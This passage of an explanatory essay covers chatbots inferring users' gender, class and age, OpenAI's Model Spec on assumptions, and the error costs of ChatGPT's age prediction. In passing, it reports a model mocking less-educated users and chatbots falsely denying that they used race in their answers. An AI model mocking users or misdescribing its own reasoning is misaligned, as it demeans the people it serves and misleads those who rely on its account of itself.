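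- Three participants, including another woman, found that the "male" setting gave them longer and more detailed answers.
- One participant noticed that answers became much shorter when he or she changed the education or socioeconomic setting.

Pinning an attribute steers the model, so these findings do not show how LLaMa2Chat responds to people who have never changed the settings. The participants also knew which setting they had chosen when they judged the new answer, so they may have noticed differences they expected to find. Establishing that the "male" setting improves answers would require a blind comparison of many of them.

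The man who planned the Maldives trip also had a problem that didn't involve pinning. He had not stated his gender, but the dashboard showed it as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Chen and colleagues saw several cases in which a reading was wrong about the user but matched the chatbot's behavior. This is some evidence that the display gave people useful information about the answers they received.

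One user would have welcomed a stereotypical answer for a man. If the developer had removed gender from all outfit advice, he would have lost that answer as well as the one he didn't want. Chen and colleagues conclude that letting such users understand and control the system may serve them better than automatically removing all bias. They also recognise that the biases individuals want may conflict with what is good for society. A man who wants conventional clothes affects few other people, but the same setting might make a chatbot give women less detailed answers.

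The sample limits what the ratings show about the public. Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, nine had doctoral degrees, and most came from science or technology. None had the low level of education that led Claude 3 Opus to mock users in earlier tests. People whom a display would correctly label "some schooling" or "lower class" might feel differently about seeing it.

A display can also mislead users. Probes may detect an attribute that the model doesn't use, in which case the user would be correcting an assumption that wasn't affecting the answers. The display may also omit an attribute that does affect them, since TalkTuner shows only the four that its designers chose. Building such a display also requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

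An easier method is to have the model write its assumption into the answer, as in "I've assumed that you want a job that finishes before five." Users can correct the assumption by typing one sentence. But a model's description of its own reasoning can be wrong, as it was when chatbots denied using race in Kantharuban and colleagues' study. A written assumption is most trustworthy when correcting it visibly changes the answer, in this case the jobs listed.

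### Trying to ignore the user

Earlier experiments showed that instructions, steering and ablation suppress an attribute unevenly. Even an instruction that worked perfectly could do harm by removing distinctions that matter. Some developers and researchers reduce bias by telling a model not to consider any protected characteristics. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem*, such prompts make models worse at recognising when groups should be treated differently. Even without them, models rarely scored above 0.75 on the benchmarks for this. A model scoring 0.75 wrongly treats groups alike in a quarter of cases, for example by saying that a Christian and a Jewish applicant should have equal chances of becoming a rabbi.

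A developer can instead set a standard for the answers and leave open how the model meets it. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, proposes that the linguistic patterns in a product's answers should stay consistent regardless of the "known or inferred characteristics of the user". It also wants companies to test whether their products encourage, warn or discourage some demographic groups more than others. Companies would also have to document how they prevent proxies from standing in for protected traits.

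Anyone can check much of this by changing a cue and comparing answers, without access to the model's activations. This would reveal whether a chatbot encouraged the wrestler to consider engineering but warned the dancer about the mathematics. Read literally, however, the rule on linguistic patterns would also prohibit a model from using simpler words with a child. It works better if it covers only unjustified differences, but someone still has to decide which differences are justified.

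### What developers tell their models to assume

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, some rules are fixed, but developers (the businesses and programmers who build products on OpenAI's models) or users can override certain defaults. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) announced a new version on October 29, organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent.

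The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a subsection called "consider context carefully", on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In one of its examples, someone asks for help comparing job offers, and the model may use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it (Infobae, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026).

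Under this policy, the model makes an inference and shows the user what it has assumed, but the example is easy because the user has stated the priority. It doesn't settle whether a model may assume that a pupil who takes dance class wants a caring profession, or whether disclosing the assumption would make it acceptable. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

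The document is clearer about opinions. Infobae reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer that they want one just because it predicts they would like to hear it. A model would break this rule if it gave women more liberal answers to factual political questions because it inferred that they were liberal. Kearney and colleagues' study found such answers in models from other companies but did not establish why the models gave them.

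OpenAI has also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, on the grounds that style should adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences. It treats a user's feedback and context as the evidence for those preferences. This lets a model use plainer language for someone who asks for it, but may also encourage the model to guess from someone's spelling that they want a simpler answer.

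Outsiders can test a model against a published rule, but publishing the rule doesn't show that the model follows it. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated guidelines. CNA compares the guidelines with the written "constitution" of principles that Anthropic uses to guide its models.

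### Guessing age on purpose

Some companies openly build systems to guess users' ages but would hesitate to build them for class or education. They guess age because some content can seriously harm children, and children who want that content have a reason to lie about their age. Similar reasons seldom apply to class or education.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four kinds of signal:

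- how long the account has existed
- the times of day when the user is typically active
- how usage changes over time
- the age the user has stated

OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about. None of these signals is an activation inside the chat model, so a system like this could work even if the model encoded nothing about the user's age. It could also make the same mistakes as a guess based on topics, such as classifying a teacher who often discusses homework as a pupil.

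OpenAI's age-prediction system can treat someone as a minor even if they gave an adult date of birth when they signed up, and it can later reclassify an account that OpenAI had treated as an adult's. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, from December 2025, says that the company will "default to an U18 experience", the more restrictive option, if it lacks confidence or information about someone's age.

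At first, the under-18 version mainly reduced exposure to sensitive content, such as graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, and material promoting unhealthy dieting. In August 2026, OpenAI replaced it with a fuller product, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). When a teenager seems to want a shortcut through an assignment, the chatbot can now steer them towards a study mode that works through the problem in steps. It should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The global rollout was due to finish within two weeks, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

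Adults can look up their age category in their account settings. To correct it, they have to prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the images. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. Users can also email OpenAI to object to its use of their data for age prediction.

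In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. By late November, according to its help page, verification was not available to every account. Adults moved into the teen version by an updated age prediction could still verify at any time, but others had to check whether their settings offered the option.

The system makes errors in both directions. It classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder, which drew on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million young people. The figure predates the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, and the system may have improved since. These misclassifications mattered particularly because OpenAI was planning an "Adult Mode" with erotic content, which it then postponed indefinitely.

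TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite problem, in which adults were put in the teen version and objected that they had to give up some privacy to get out. OpenAI's help page says age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rates, so users cannot tell how common either mistake is.

Meta has a similar system, which places people it identifies as minors in more restrictive Instagram accounts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). Anthropic will also start predicting which users are underage, according to the headline of Briefly's *OpenAI and Anthropic will start predicting when users are underage*. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* compares OpenAI's method with YouTube's and notes that Roblox, Substack and Reddit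 also use Persona to check ages. It criticises OpenAI for describing the selfie as identity verification without plainly calling it biometrics or facial recognition.

### When most flagged users are adults

A classifier can catch nearly all minors and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users are minors, and that a classifier flags 90% of minors and 10% of adults. The probability that a flagged user is a minor is

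P(minor | flagged) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 0.32.

Of every 1,000 users, 50 are minors and 950 are adults. The classifier flags 45 of the minors and 95 of the adults, so only 32% of flagged users are minors. This share depends heavily on how many of the product's users are minors. If 20% were, 69% of the users flagged by the same classifier would be minors.

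A 68% error rate among flagged users may be worth tolerating if missing a minor is much worse than restricting an adult. The developer can also adjust the classifier's threshold for flagging people. Suppose a lower threshold flags 98% of minors and 30% of adults. The table compares four choices for 1,000 users, counting the harm of restricting one adult as 1.

| | Restrict nobody | Restrict flagged users | Lower the threshold | Restrict everyone |
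|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors left unprotected | 50 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Adults restricted | 0 | 95 | 285 | 950 |
| Total cost if missing a minor costs 1 | 50 | 100 | 286 | 950 |
| Total cost if missing a minor costs 10 | 500 | 145 | 295 | 950 |
| Total cost if missing a minor costs 100 | 5,000 | 595 | 385 | 950 |

If missing a minor and restricting an adult are equally bad, the developer should restrict nobody. The original classifier protects 45 minors but restricts 95 adults, so it is worth using only if missing a minor is more than about 2.1 times as bad as restricting an adult (95 / 45 ≈ 2.1). Lowering the threshold protects four more minors but restricts another 190 adults, so it makes sense only if missing a minor is more than 47.5 times as bad. OpenAI chooses the under-18 version when in doubt, which implies that it considers missing a minor much worse than restricting an adult.

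An easy appeal reduces the harm of wrongly restricting adults. If 76 of the 95 restricted adults verified their age without much trouble, only 19 would remain in the teen version, and the classifier could be worthwhile even if missing a minor were less serious than restricting an adult. But the 76 would have given up some privacy, and the other 19 may be the adults who lack suitable documents or least want to send a company a picture of their face. Appeals also correct only one kind of error, since a teenager in the adult version has no reason to appeal.

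Some protections also burden adults more than others. A reminder to take a break hardly inconveniences an adult, so even a weak guess that the user is a minor could justify one. Blocking violent role play may be a loss to an adult writing a war novel, so it would need a more confident guess. A developer could set a separate threshold for each protection, but ChatGPT for Teens applies them as a package, so a single prediction determines whether an adult gets both the reminder and the block.
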